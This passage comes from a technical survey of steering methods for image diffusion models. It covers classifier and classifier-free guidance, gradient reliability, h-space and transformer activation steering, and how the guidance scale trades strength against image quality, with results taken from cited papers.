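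Averaging gradients also weakens guidance early in sampling. Vaeth and colleagues start their average at zero to limit the influence of the first gradients, which are unreliable. With $\beta=0.99$, the average reaches only about a third of full strength after the first tenth of 400 steps. A large guidance scale can compensate for the reduced strength, but it can't add information that the early gradients lack.

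Part of the problem comes from what the generator predicts. Most of the models discussed so far predict noise, and the formula for $\hat{x}_0$ then divides by $\sqrt{a_t}$. An error in the predicted noise is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$ in the denoised estimate. This factor is about 0.3 at $a_t=0.9$, but about 10 at $a_t=0.01$ and nearly 160 at the highest noise level of Ho and colleagues' schedule. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares noise prediction with two alternatives. Predicting the clean image directly avoids the amplification, while predicting a velocity, the difference between the clean image and the noise, keeps it bounded.

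The first test used points that lie along two crossed lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. The three networks had the same architecture and training, apart from the prediction target. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples stayed close to the lines with clean-image prediction, compared with 21.5% with velocity prediction and 0.5% with noise prediction.

The gap was smaller on real images. Lee and Lee steered ImageNet generators towards 143 bird species and compared the results with real photographs of those species. At a matched accuracy of about 26.6%, the FID was 32.9 for a generator that predicts clean images, 34.7 for one that predicts velocity and 38.1 for one that predicts noise. These generators also differ in architecture, size and whether they work on pixels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prediction target as well as the crossed lines do. Predicting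 the clean image directly removes the amplification, but the prediction is still blurry because the best prediction is an average.

Ordinary classifiers do better when they only have to refine what a generator would have made anyway. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) lists a better FID on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels for an off-the-shelf classifier applied to the denoised estimate (2.37) than for Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier (2.97). The generator already took the class label as an input, which made steering much easier than with an unconditional generator, where the classifier has to establish the class by itself.

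### Classifier-free guidance

If a generator can take the attribute as an input, it already contains a classifier of sorts. Rearranging the earlier formula for the conditional score, which came from Bayes' rule, gives this classifier's gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y\mid x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid y)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t).$$

The gradient of this implicit classifier is the conditional score minus the unconditional score. Substituting the difference into the guided score, and writing it in terms of predicted noise, gives

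$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for a blank label. As before, $s=1$ gives the ordinary conditional score.

Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, where they write the scale as $w$, with $s=1+w$. Training randomly replaces the label with the blank one, so that a single network learns to predict both with and without the label. Replacing the label in 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, and 50% was worse.

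The strongest argument for classifier-free guidance is its simplicity. It takes a one-line change to the training code and needs no second network. When the condition is a text prompt, the operator also isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, Ho and Salimans reached an FID of 2.43 with 256 steps, against 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model. But each step runs the generator twice. With 128 steps, which takes comparable compute, their best FID was 3.02, about the same as Dhariwal and Nichol's.

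The implicit classifier isn't quite a classifier, because its derivation assumes exact scores, and the difference between two outputs of an unconstrained network is generally not the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans add that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule often gives a worse classifier than training one directly, so the method was not guaranteed to work. A more practical limitation for ethical constraints is that the method gives a direction but no probability, so the operator can't tell from the calculation whether the image now has the attribute. The generator can also follow only the conditions it learned during training.

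*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that derives the method from an idealised classifier in the same way, describes its version as reflecting modern practice. Current open models support this description. Black Forest Labs trained its text-to-image model *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* without guidance distillation, and the example in the model card uses 50 steps and a guidance scale of 4.0. The model belongs to a family released in January 2026, according to the company's code repository, *FLUX.2* (2025). These are rectified flow models, which predict a velocity and are closely related to diffusion models.

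The larger *FLUX.2 dev* from Black Forest Labs, with 32 billion parameters, uses classifier-free guidance indirectly. Its model card describes it as "trained using guidance distillation", which means teaching a network to produce the guided prediction in a single pass instead of two, usually with the scale as an extra input. DiffSynth-Studio, a toolkit for running image models, documents separate settings for the two kinds of guidance. The embedded scale is 3.5 by default, while true classifier-free guidance is off unless the user raises its scale above 1. Anyone comparing scales between models should check which setting a number refers to.

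### Accurate probabilities, useless gradients

Training on cross-entropy makes a classifier's probabilities accurate. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu asked whether this training also makes the gradient accurate. They measured the accuracy of the probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's, averaged over noisy images. The average cross-entropy equals this divergence plus a constant, so training reduces both.

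In general, accurate probabilities do not guarantee an accurate gradient. The counterexample takes the true probability and adds a fine ripple to it:

$$\hat p_n(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\big[1+\delta_n\sin(n x_1)\big].$$

Here $x_1$ is one coordinate of the input, $n$ is the frequency of the ripple and $\delta_n$ is its height. (The ripple applies only where the true probability is safely below 1, so that the result stays a valid probability.) Compared with the true gradient, the gradient of $\log\hat p_n$ has the extra term

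$$\frac{n\,\delta_n\cos(n x_1)}{1+\delta_n\sin(n x_1)}.$$

The error in the probabilities depends on the ripple's height, but the error in the gradient depends on its height times its frequency. If $\delta_n=1/n$, the height approaches zero as $n$ grows, but the slope stays just as steep.

Sahu and colleagues tested this in 50 dimensions, with true probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. As $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000, the divergence fell from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. The squared length of the true gradient averages only about 0.18 here, so ignoring the classifier would give a smaller error than following one whose probabilities are almost perfect. With a taller ripple, $\delta_n=1/\sqrt{n}$, the divergence still fell, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

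The true probabilities cannot have ripples like this, because adding Gaussian noise to the data smooths them out. This suggests a condition to impose on the classifier. Sahu and colleagues prove that if the data are bounded, if the classifier's log-probability has a slope and curvature within limits that the true one also obeys, and if the divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2$ for a small enough $\varepsilon$, then

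$$\text{gradient error}\;\le\;\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{(1-a_t)\,P(y)}\,\big(d+\text{logarithmic terms}\big).$$

In this bound, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $C$ is a constant and $P(y)$ is the label's overall share. Ignoring logarithms, the gradient error is at most of order $d\varepsilon$. The divergence is $\varepsilon^2$, so it must fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold. The paper also constructs a case in which the gradient error is of order $\varepsilon$, so no proof could improve on that rate under the same conditions.

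The factor $1/P(y)$ makes the bound looser for rare labels. Training averages the loss over all images, whereas guidance needs a good gradient on images with the wanted label. If only about 1% of images have the label, as with blond men in CelebA, a classifier can do badly on them with little effect on its average loss. At the same $\varepsilon$, the bound for a 1% label is 50 times looser than for one that half the images have. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon\le P(y)/\sqrt2$, which for a 1% label means a divergence of at most 0.00005. A low average loss is therefore less reassuring for rare labels, which people often want to steer towards, although a looser bound doesn't prove that the gradient is worse.

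Sahu and colleagues caution that their theorem's conditions on slope and curvature may not hold for typical deep networks. For those networks, the theorem is better read as advice to prefer smooth classifiers than as a guarantee. They tested this advice on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using two noise-trained networks that differed only in their activation functions, one smooth and the other with sharp corners. The networks had nearly the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy (0.4013 and 0.4018), but the smooth one had much smaller gradients and curvature, and a separate classifier recognised more of the digits made with it as the intended ones. This is good evidence that smoothness matters when accuracy is equal, but the result may not carry over to more complex images such as faces.

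Overconfidence spoils a gradient in the opposite way. For a two-way classifier with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$,

$$\nabla_x\log p=(1-p)\,\nabla_x f(x),$$

which vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. If the classifier is nearly certain about a half-formed image, guidance stops before the attribute is really there. Javid and colleagues found that the most confident quarter of their samples stayed close to certainty for most of the sampling process.

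One remedy is calibration, adjusting the classifier so that, for instance, its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Javid and colleagues fine-tuned a noise-trained ImageNet classifier with a calibration penalty, which modestly improved the FID from 6.15 to 5.94. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79, while recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. They also tried leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a penalty during sampling to keep its output from collapsing onto one class. With an ordinary classifier applied to the denoised estimate, this lowered the FID from 2.19 to 2.13 at best.

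### Raising the score without changing the image

Following a classifier's gradient can also raise its log-probability without producing what a person would recognise as the attribute. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that flip a classifier's answer, come from following the same kind of gradient. Ho and Salimans worried that such adversarial effects might be the only reason classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception Score, since both metrics rely on image classifiers. Classifier-free guidance produced a similar trade-off between the two metrics without a classifier gradient, which suggests that adversarial effects are not the whole explanation.

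In training-free guidance, a generator can score higher on classifier accuracy while producing worse images. In Lee and Lee's bird experiments, strong guidance brought the noise-predicting generator to 29.6% accuracy, above the 26.0% of the generator that predicts clean images. But many of its birds had the same pose and the same dark background, and its FID against real photographs of each species was worse, at 36.7 compared with 30.6. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on such methods and found only two that reported a metric able to detect this problem.

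Their test at least used one classifier to steer and another to grade. This separation is essential for group proportions. If an operator steers a batch until a gender classifier labels half the faces as women, and then reports that classifier's count, the result will look right even if some faces changed only in ways that the classifier responds to.

### Steering without a classifier gradient

Because the gradient causes so much of the trouble, some researchers have stopped computing it during sampling. Wang and colleagues prepare the steering in advance from labelled examples. At high noise, they fit one Gaussian to images of the target class and another to all images, then calculate how to denoise the current image under each. They steer the image using the difference between the two results. This resembles classifier-free guidance, with simple formulas in place of the conditional and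 unconditional networks. At lower noise, they shift the generator's internal activations in a direction learned from the examples.

They compared this with the alternatives on CIFAR-10, using a generator trained without labels and 100 deterministic steps.

| Method | Accuracy | FID | Seconds for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-free guidance | 77.1% | 73.9 | 101.7 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 86.0% | 41.9 | 6.9 |
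| Wang and colleagues | 96.6% | 41.4 | 6.2 |

On four ImageNet classes, accuracy was 75.8%, against 59.8% for training-free guidance, and sampling took 7.9 seconds per image instead of 79.7. The preparation took about 25 minutes, and the faster sampling made up for that time after 22 images. On bird species mostly absent from the generator's training data, accuracy was only 14.1%, against 2.2% for training-free guidance.

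The speed and accuracy of Wang and colleagues' method carry over to faces, but the improvement in image quality does not. For blond men, the method reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for training-free guidance. That is impressive for such a rare combination, since 97% of the blond people in the data are women. For combinations of gender and age, however, the faces were of lower quality, with a log-KID (a relative of FID for which lower is also better) of −2.0, against −3.9 for a single-pass version of training-free guidance.

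*Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (Shenoy, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's predictions without its gradient. An ordinary classifier evaluates the denoised estimate from a class-conditional generator. If the probability of the wanted class is below a threshold, the sampler finds the most likely wrong class and applies the classifier-free guidance formula with that class in place of the blank label. The guidance scale increases as the probability of the wanted class falls. For example, if an image of a malamute is drifting towards a husky, the sampler would push it away from huskies in particular.

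Adding this method to another guidance method on a large ImageNet generator raised the share of correctly classified images from 90.2% to 94.3% and improved a FID-like distance from 24.83 to 23.09. The method doesn't depend on the classifier's gradient, but the classifier's mistakes still affect the results. It also needs a generator that can already produce both classes on request.

### Picking and checking a classifier

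The following procedure puts the cheap checks before the expensive ones.

1. **Check what the generator already accepts.** If a prompt or label can express the attribute, start with classifier-free guidance. The operator will still need a classifier to measure the results.
2. **Otherwise, choose by the data available.** With enough labelled images, including images of the rare groups, train a classifier on noisy images with the generator's own noise schedule and smooth activation functions. With only an existing classifier, use the denoised estimate and average the gradients over steps. With a modest set of examples of the target, consider a method that needs no gradient during sampling.
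3. **Test the probabilities at each noise level and for each label.** Feed the classifier exactly what it will receive during sampling. Look at accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration separately for the rare labels, because an overall average can hide a failure on them.
4. **Test the gradient.** Add the same noise to an image at neighbouring levels and see how much the gradient changes. Large jumps suggest a rough classifier, and gradients near zero on half-formed images suggest an overconfident one.
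5. **Steer a small batch from fixed starting noise.** Compare each image with its unguided version, and have people judge whether the intended attribute changed and what else changed with it.
6. **Grade the batch with a different classifier.** It should have a different architecture and, if possible, different training data. Compare the images with real ones of the target class as well. If the steering classifier reports far more successes than the independent one or the human judges, reject it or lower the scale and test again.

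## Steering through the model's internal activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Adding a fixed set of numbers to them during sampling can give an image an attribute without a classifier gradient. Wang and colleagues do this at lower noise levels, using an idea from image editing.

### The bottleneck and how to edit it

Many diffusion models predict noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages to a small grid and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The smallest grid is the bottleneck. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, called the space of the bottleneck's activations *h-space*. For 256 × 256 pixel images, the bottleneck in their diagram is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position.

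They chose the bottleneck layer because no skip connection feeds directly into it and it has to represent the image compactly. They also tried the same edit at every other layer. Edits at the first six layers hardly changed the image. Edits at the two layers next to the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and edits at the layers after those produced severe artifacts.

Kwon and colleagues add a smile by training a small network that takes the bottleneck activations $h_t$ and outputs a change $\Delta h_t$, while the diffusion model stays frozen. The training signal comes from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. An edit scores well if it moves the image in the same direction in that space as the text moves from "face" to "smiling face". A second term penalises unnecessary changes to the picture. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics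 cards.

The edit changes only part of the DDIM step, which uses the predicted noise both in the denoised estimate and in the noise that goes back in. If the edit changes the predicted noise by $\Delta\epsilon$, then $x_{t-1}$ moves by

$$\left(-\frac{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\sqrt{a_t}}+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\right)\Delta\epsilon.$$

With $a_t=0.5$ and $a_{t-1}=0.505$, the two terms are −0.711 and +0.704, so 99% of the edit cancels out. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the edited activations for the denoised estimate only:

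$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0(x_t;\,h_t+\Delta h_t)+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t;\,h_t).$$

Now nothing offsets the −0.711, and the edit is about 100 times stronger.

However, small effects at each step can add up. Classifier guidance with DDIM also changes the predicted noise in both terms of the update, and it works because its many small shifts point in a consistent direction. Kwon and colleagues showed that a change to both terms left the image looking the same, but their change was random noise, which is less likely to build up. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found that h-space edits also work without the asymmetry. Dropping the asymmetry halves the computation, since the asymmetric step runs the network once with the edit and once without.

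Kwon and colleagues edit only during the earlier, noisier part of sampling, when the content of the image takes shape. With 1,000 noise levels, adding a smile requires edits from level 1,000 down to 513, and turning a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait requires them down to 321. They then denoise normally, and during the last 167 levels they also add fresh noise to sharpen the result. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still describes h-space editing in these three phases.

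### Linearity and consistency

Kwon and colleagues report that one fixed vector has roughly the same effect on every image and at every step, which would make an edit easy to reuse. Their evidence is mostly example images rather than measurements.

A smile edit optimised on a single face also made other faces smile when added to them. An edit optimised directly on the predicted noise distorted the other faces. In a test of linearity, multiplying the smile edit by different amounts changed the smile gradually, and negative multiples removed it even though training had used only positive ones. Adding the edits for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" combined their effects.

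For consistency across steps, they averaged the edit over 20 images and then over all the steps in the editing phase. For attributes common in the training data, using this average at every step gave nearly the same pictures as the step-by-step edits, with occasional differences in details such as hair. The average was less reliable for styles absent from the training data. The step-by-step edits also drifted further from it as sampling went on.

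Later measurements support a weaker version of both properties. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of suppressing sexual content in Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. On a set of 931 prompts, the unsteered model produced inappropriate images 37% of the time. Subtracting a "sexual" vector reduced this to 30%, while adding a separately learned "anti-sexual" vector instead reduced it to 22%. Reversing a vector therefore works, but not as well as learning the opposite one.

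Wang and colleagues found that class directions measured at low noise stayed well aligned with those at intermediate noise, but not with those at high noise. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) report in *SCALEX* that the raw activations depend heavily on the step. A vector could still be reusable across steps, because the difference between a smiling and an unsmiling face can stay about the same even when the activations change a lot.

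### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method is a difference of means. Record the activations for images with the attribute and for images without it, average each group, and subtract:

$$v=\operatorname{mean}(h\mid\text{with})-\operatorname{mean}(h\mid\text{without}).$$

Haas and colleagues did this for generators that take no text or labels. The method needs labelled examples, which an attribute classifier can supply by sorting generated images. The classifier runs only during preparation and doesn't need a usable gradient. Its labelling mistakes still end up in the average, along with any other differences between the groups. For example, if most of the people with glasses are older, the vector for glasses will also make people look older.

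Li and colleagues avoid labels by optimising a vector to fill a gap in a text prompt. To find the direction for "woman", they proceed as follows:

1. Generate about 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Add noise to one of these images and have the frozen model predict the noise, with the prompt "a photo of a person" and a trainable vector $c$ added to the bottleneck.
3. Adjust $c$ to reduce the squared error of the prediction, and repeat for 10,000 steps.

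The shortened prompt doesn't mention gender, so $c$ can reduce the error by supplying it. This method needs no human labels or outside classifier, but the generator must already be able to draw the concept on request. The vectors also work with other prompts. For example, the gender vectors learned from "person" work on "doctor", and Li and colleagues balance a batch by randomly adding the male or female vector for each image. A "running" vector learned from pictures of dogs also produced images of running cats.

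Unsupervised methods find directions without being given a concept to look for. Haas and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a way to learn a set of directions that are easy to tell apart. Training generates an image, picks a direction and a strength at random, and generates a shifted version from the same starting noise. A second network predicts the direction and strength from the two images. It can do this well only if each direction has a distinct visible effect.

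But the directions are also easy to tell apart if each one turns every image into its own meaningless pattern. This happened on handwritten digits when the only safeguard was a penalty on pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by adding a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish shifted images from ordinary generated ones, and requiring the shifted images to pass as ordinary.

Unsupervised discovery needs only the generator, but a person has to look at the results and name each direction. Li and colleagues point out that the directions found may not include the attribute someone wants. The approach is therefore better for exploring a model than for meeting a requirement set in advance.

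Zeng and colleagues steer text-to-image models by recording the bottleneck activations for a prompt and using them directly as the steering direction. To avoid differences between denoising steps, they add a small component that lets the model estimate an image from noise in one pass, and record the activations from that pass.

### Strength

With a direction $v$, the edit at each step is

$$h\leftarrow h+\lambda v,$$

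where the strength $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the vector. When Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8, their images changed gradually towards the concept.

A larger strength $\lambda$ pushes harder, as a larger guidance scale $s$ does. At $s=1$, classifier guidance gives the conditional score from Bayes' rule, but no value of $\lambda$ has an equivalent meaning, because doubling the length of $v$ and halving $\lambda$ gives exactly the same edit. Strengths from different papers therefore can't be compared without the lengths of the vectors. Li and colleagues use $\lambda=1$ because they optimised their vectors at that strength. Wang and colleagues scale the vector to length 1 and multiply it by the size of the current activations, so their strength is a fraction of that size.

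Guidance also adapts to the image, because a classifier's gradient shrinks as it becomes confident that a face has glasses. Steering with $\lambda v$ adds the same shift even when the face already has them, so too large a $\lambda$ affects even images that needed no steering. Li and colleagues learned seven safety vectors and settled on combining two. They found that combining more vectors removed more harmful content but reduced image quality, and that images drifted from their prompts when the combined vector was large.

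The number of steps also affects the total shift, at least with the asymmetric edit. Each step adds a shift of about the same size, however small the step is, so the total would be 25 times as large with 1,000 steps as with 40. Kwon and colleagues train with 40 steps and sample with 1,000, so they multiply each shift by 0.04.

Some methods also vary the strength of the edit during sampling. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026), which steers the style of Stable Diffusion images, suppresses the edit in the early steps and increases it near the end, roughly the reverse of Kwon and colleagues' schedule. The difference may reflect the methods' goals, since Kwon and colleagues say theirs seldom changes an image's overall style.

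### Removing an unwanted correlation

If a "blond" vector also makes people look more like women, one remedy is to remove the part of it that points along the "woman" vector. Haas and colleagues do this by projection. For an attribute vector $v_1$ and an unwanted direction $v_2$,

$$v_1'=v_1-\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{v_2\cdot v_2}\,v_2.$$

Take $v_1=(2,1)$ for "blond" and $v_2=(1,1)$ for "woman". Their dot product is 3, and $v_2\cdot v_2=2$, so

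$$v_1'=(2,1)-1.5\times(1,1)=(0.5,-0.5).$$

The original vector has a length of 2.24 and the remainder has a length of 0.71, less than a third of the original. In general, the fraction of the length that remains is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. This is 87% at $c=0.5$, 31% at $c=0.95$, and 14% at $c=0.99$.

An operator can multiply the remainder by three to restore its length, but this also multiplies its errors. Suppose the estimate of $v_1$ contains an error of length 0.2 at right angles to $v_2$. The error is 9% of the vector's length before the projection and 28% after it, and rescaling does not change that ratio. More examples would reduce the error, but examples that separate two strongly correlated attributes are rare.

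The projection can also overshoot. Suppose that the first coordinate really is blondness and the second is femaleness. The ideal "blond" vector would be $(2,0)$, but the projection gives $(0.5,-0.5)$, which makes the hair slightly blonder and the person *more male*. This happens because women in the data are more often blond, so the "woman" vector $v_2$ is also contaminated with some blondness, which the projection removes too. A vector perpendicular to the estimated gender vector can therefore still affect gender.

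A better starting point is to compare blond women with non-blond women and blond men with non-blond men, then average the two differences. This keeps most of the gender difference out of the vector, but it requires enough images of blond men, which are rare in CelebA.

### Transformers have no bottleneck

Many recent image generators are diffusion transformers. A transformer divides the image into small patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. The number of tokens typically stays the same from block to block, so no layer is an obvious compact summary of the image, as a U-Net's bottleneck is. In models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the words of the prompt are tokens too. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes image and text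 tokens in two separate streams that exchange information through attention. Steering such a model requires choosing a stream, a block and a point within the block.

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) steer the text stream of FLUX.1. They run the model on pairs of prompts with and without a concept, using the same starting noise for both, and average the differences between the activations. Twenty pairs are enough for a concrete object. To suppress the concept, they subtract the resulting vectors during sampling, using a separate vector for each text token.

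They intervene after each chosen block rather than inside it so that the change corrects both the block's input $X$ and the update $R$ that the block adds to it. Let $X^-$ and $R^-$ be the values for the prompt without the concept, and $X^+$ and $R^+$ the values for the prompt with it. Changing only $R^-$ to $R^+$ gives $X^-+R^+$, which still contains the input from the prompt without the concept. Applying the difference between the two outputs to $X^-+R^-$ gives $X^++R^+$ exactly, at least for the pair that the difference came from.

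An experiment on removing the cartoon dog Snoopy supports this choice. Steering at the attention output and steering after the block suppressed Snoopy about equally well. But steering at the attention output changed pictures of ordinary dogs more, with an FID of 56 from the unsteered pictures, compared with 37 for steering after the block. Konovalova and colleagues also varied the steering strength. In the table below, a higher CLIP score means the images match the prompt better.

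| Strength | CLIP score, Snoopy | CLIP score, ordinary dogs | FID of ordinary dogs from unsteered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 28.0 | 24.6 | – |
| 0 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 24.6 | 37.2 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 24.4 | 41.1 |

At strength 0, SHIFT still steers a separate summary of the whole prompt, which explains why its images differ from the unsteered model's. The pictures of ordinary dogs matched their prompt almost as well at every strength, but they changed more as the strength increased. A metric that measures only how well images match the prompt would miss this side effect.

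One vector per block, computed at the first sampling step, worked about as well as separate vectors for every step. This extends Kwon and colleagues' finding about consistency to a very different network. However, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), which steers music and other audio, computes a separate vector for each step.

The audio paper uses activation patching to choose which layers to steer. This involves copying a layer's activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes to match. The paper also tests choosing the layers whose activations best distinguish the concept. The two methods often led to different layers, and steering often worked less well with the second method, since a layer can contain plenty of information about an attribute even if the rest of the network barely uses that information.

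Wang and colleagues' method also works on a transformer, though less well than on U-Nets. On an ImageNet transformer, adding activation steering to their high-noise correction raised accuracy from 12.9% to 61.3%. The FID improved from 221 to 152, which is still poor.

### Sparse features

A single vector usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them before anyone chooses a direction. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which only a few entries can be non-zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept.

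*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) uses this to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 stop depicting particular people. The reconstruction is linear in $z$, so a change in the features translates directly into a change in the activations:

$$\Delta h=\Delta z\,W^{\top},$$

where $W$ contains the autoencoder's learned directions. The method adds only this difference to the original activation, so whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place. The edit happens in the text encoder, before image generation begins. It can change how the model reads a name, but it can't respond to what appears in the half-formed image.

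Training a sparse autoencoder takes many more activations than averaging 20 pairs, but one autoencoder can serve many concepts. Someone still has to identify which features correspond to the target concept.

### Compared with classifier guidance

Steering with a vector doesn't always take much less computation than classifier guidance, even though adding the vector takes almost none. Kwon and colleagues' asymmetric step and Wang and colleagues' steered step both run the generator twice, and a second pass through a large generator can take more computation than running a small classifier. This is why Wang and colleagues' method was only slightly faster than guidance with a noise-trained classifier.

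A steering vector is easy to store and switch on, but it is computed for one layer of one model, whereas a classifier trained on noisy samples can steer any generator that uses the same noising process. Vectors do sometimes transfer between closely related models. Konovalova and colleagues computed vectors on FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled version that needs only four steps, and found that they worked almost as well on FLUX.1 dev as vectors computed on dev itself.

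Classifier guidance is in principle more precise because, unlike a fixed vector, its gradient depends on the current image and comes with a probability. Konovalova and colleagues restore some of this feedback by training a linear classifier on the activations and using it to increase the steering strength while the concept is still present. Small attributes remain difficult. At the highest strength they tested for removing glasses, the share of images with glasses fell only from 93% to 52%, and the pictures changed considerably in other ways. They describe restricting an edit to one part of the image as an open problem.

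Classifier guidance and fixed vectors both inherit correlations from their examples. A classifier's gradient can also exploit the classifier's weaknesses in each image, which a fixed vector cannot do, but the vector's errors may be harder to notice. When Kwon and colleagues added to h-space a random vector of the same length as their smile edit, the faces stayed realistic and changed only slightly, sometimes in a recognisable attribute. Such changes would hardly affect FID or precision, so an operator has to check the attributes that the edit was not meant to change.

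## Setting the guidance strength, and what it costs in image quality

Steering with guidance requires choosing a scale $s$, which involves a trade-off between guidance strength and image quality. Dhariwal and Nichol published the classic measurements of this trade-off, on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Their generators date from 2021 and newer ones are far better, but the trade-off remains.

| Generator | Scale $s$ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
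|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 0 | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The class-conditional generator takes the label as an input, so $s=0$ means ordinary conditional sampling. Raising the scale from 0 to 1 increases precision by 0.13, lowers recall by 0.11, and cuts FID by more than half. Going from 1 to 10 increases precision by only another 0.06, lowers recall by another 0.20, and nearly doubles FID. FID reflects both quality and variety, so it is best at an intermediate scale. The Inception Score does not measure variety within a class and keeps rising with the scale, so tuning by that score alone would select the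 least varied images in the table.

### When the scale is too low

With exact networks, guiding the unconditional generator at $s=1$ would reproduce the class-conditional generator at $s=0$, which has an FID of 10.94. The measured FID was 33.03, worse than with no guidance. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of about 50% on the finished images, but Dhariwal and Nichol did not see that class when they looked at them. The theory is sound here, so the discrepancy must come from the trained networks or the finite number of sampling steps. An inaccurate classifier gradient is an obvious possible cause.

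In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) give a geometric account of why a larger scale helps. They trained small models on one-dimensional data in two narrow clusters, at −1 and 1, and plotted the path of each sample. As the scale rose, guidance bent the paths away from the classifier's decision boundary, where the classes are hardest to distinguish. At a low scale, some samples stay near the boundary and look like a mix of both classes. Raising the scale clears them out, along with any legitimate images that happened to be borderline.

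They also found that an unconditional model plus a classifier behaved differently from a conditional model even at $s=1$. Errors in the trained networks are a more likely cause than the one they give, which is the assumption that noising does not depend on the label. That assumption holds by design, since the training program draws the noise without using the label. Network error also fits another of their results, in which a sizeable share of one class ended up in the wrong cluster when they swapped in a linear classifier and kept everything else the same.

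At $s=10$, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier assigned the intended class a probability of nearly 100%, and the images did show that class. The FID of 12.00 is close to the unguided class-conditional generator's 10.94, but recall is lower, at 0.44 compared with 0.63. An operator who compared only FID would miss most of this drop in recall.

### The tilted distribution

Dhariwal and Nichol explained the trade-off by saying that guidance samples from the tilted distribution, proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$. A large $s$ favours the images for which the classifier assigns the highest probability to $y$, which would account for both the better quality and the lower variety. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, a 2026 paper on making batches more diverse, still gives a version of this explanation as an approximation.

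Guidance tilts the noisy distribution at each noise level. For almost any scale other than 0 and 1, the result differs from the tilted distribution with noise added, as in the earlier example with two groups.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) uses two classes that never overlap to show that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. For such classes, $p(y\mid x)$ is exactly 0 or 1 on clean data, so raising it to a power changes nothing and the tilted distribution is the same for every positive $s$. If guidance sampled from that distribution, the scale would have no effect. In the experiment, the classes were two unit squares of evenly spread points, one centred at −2 and the other at 2. As the scale increased, samples for the right-hand square crowded towards the edge farthest from the other square.

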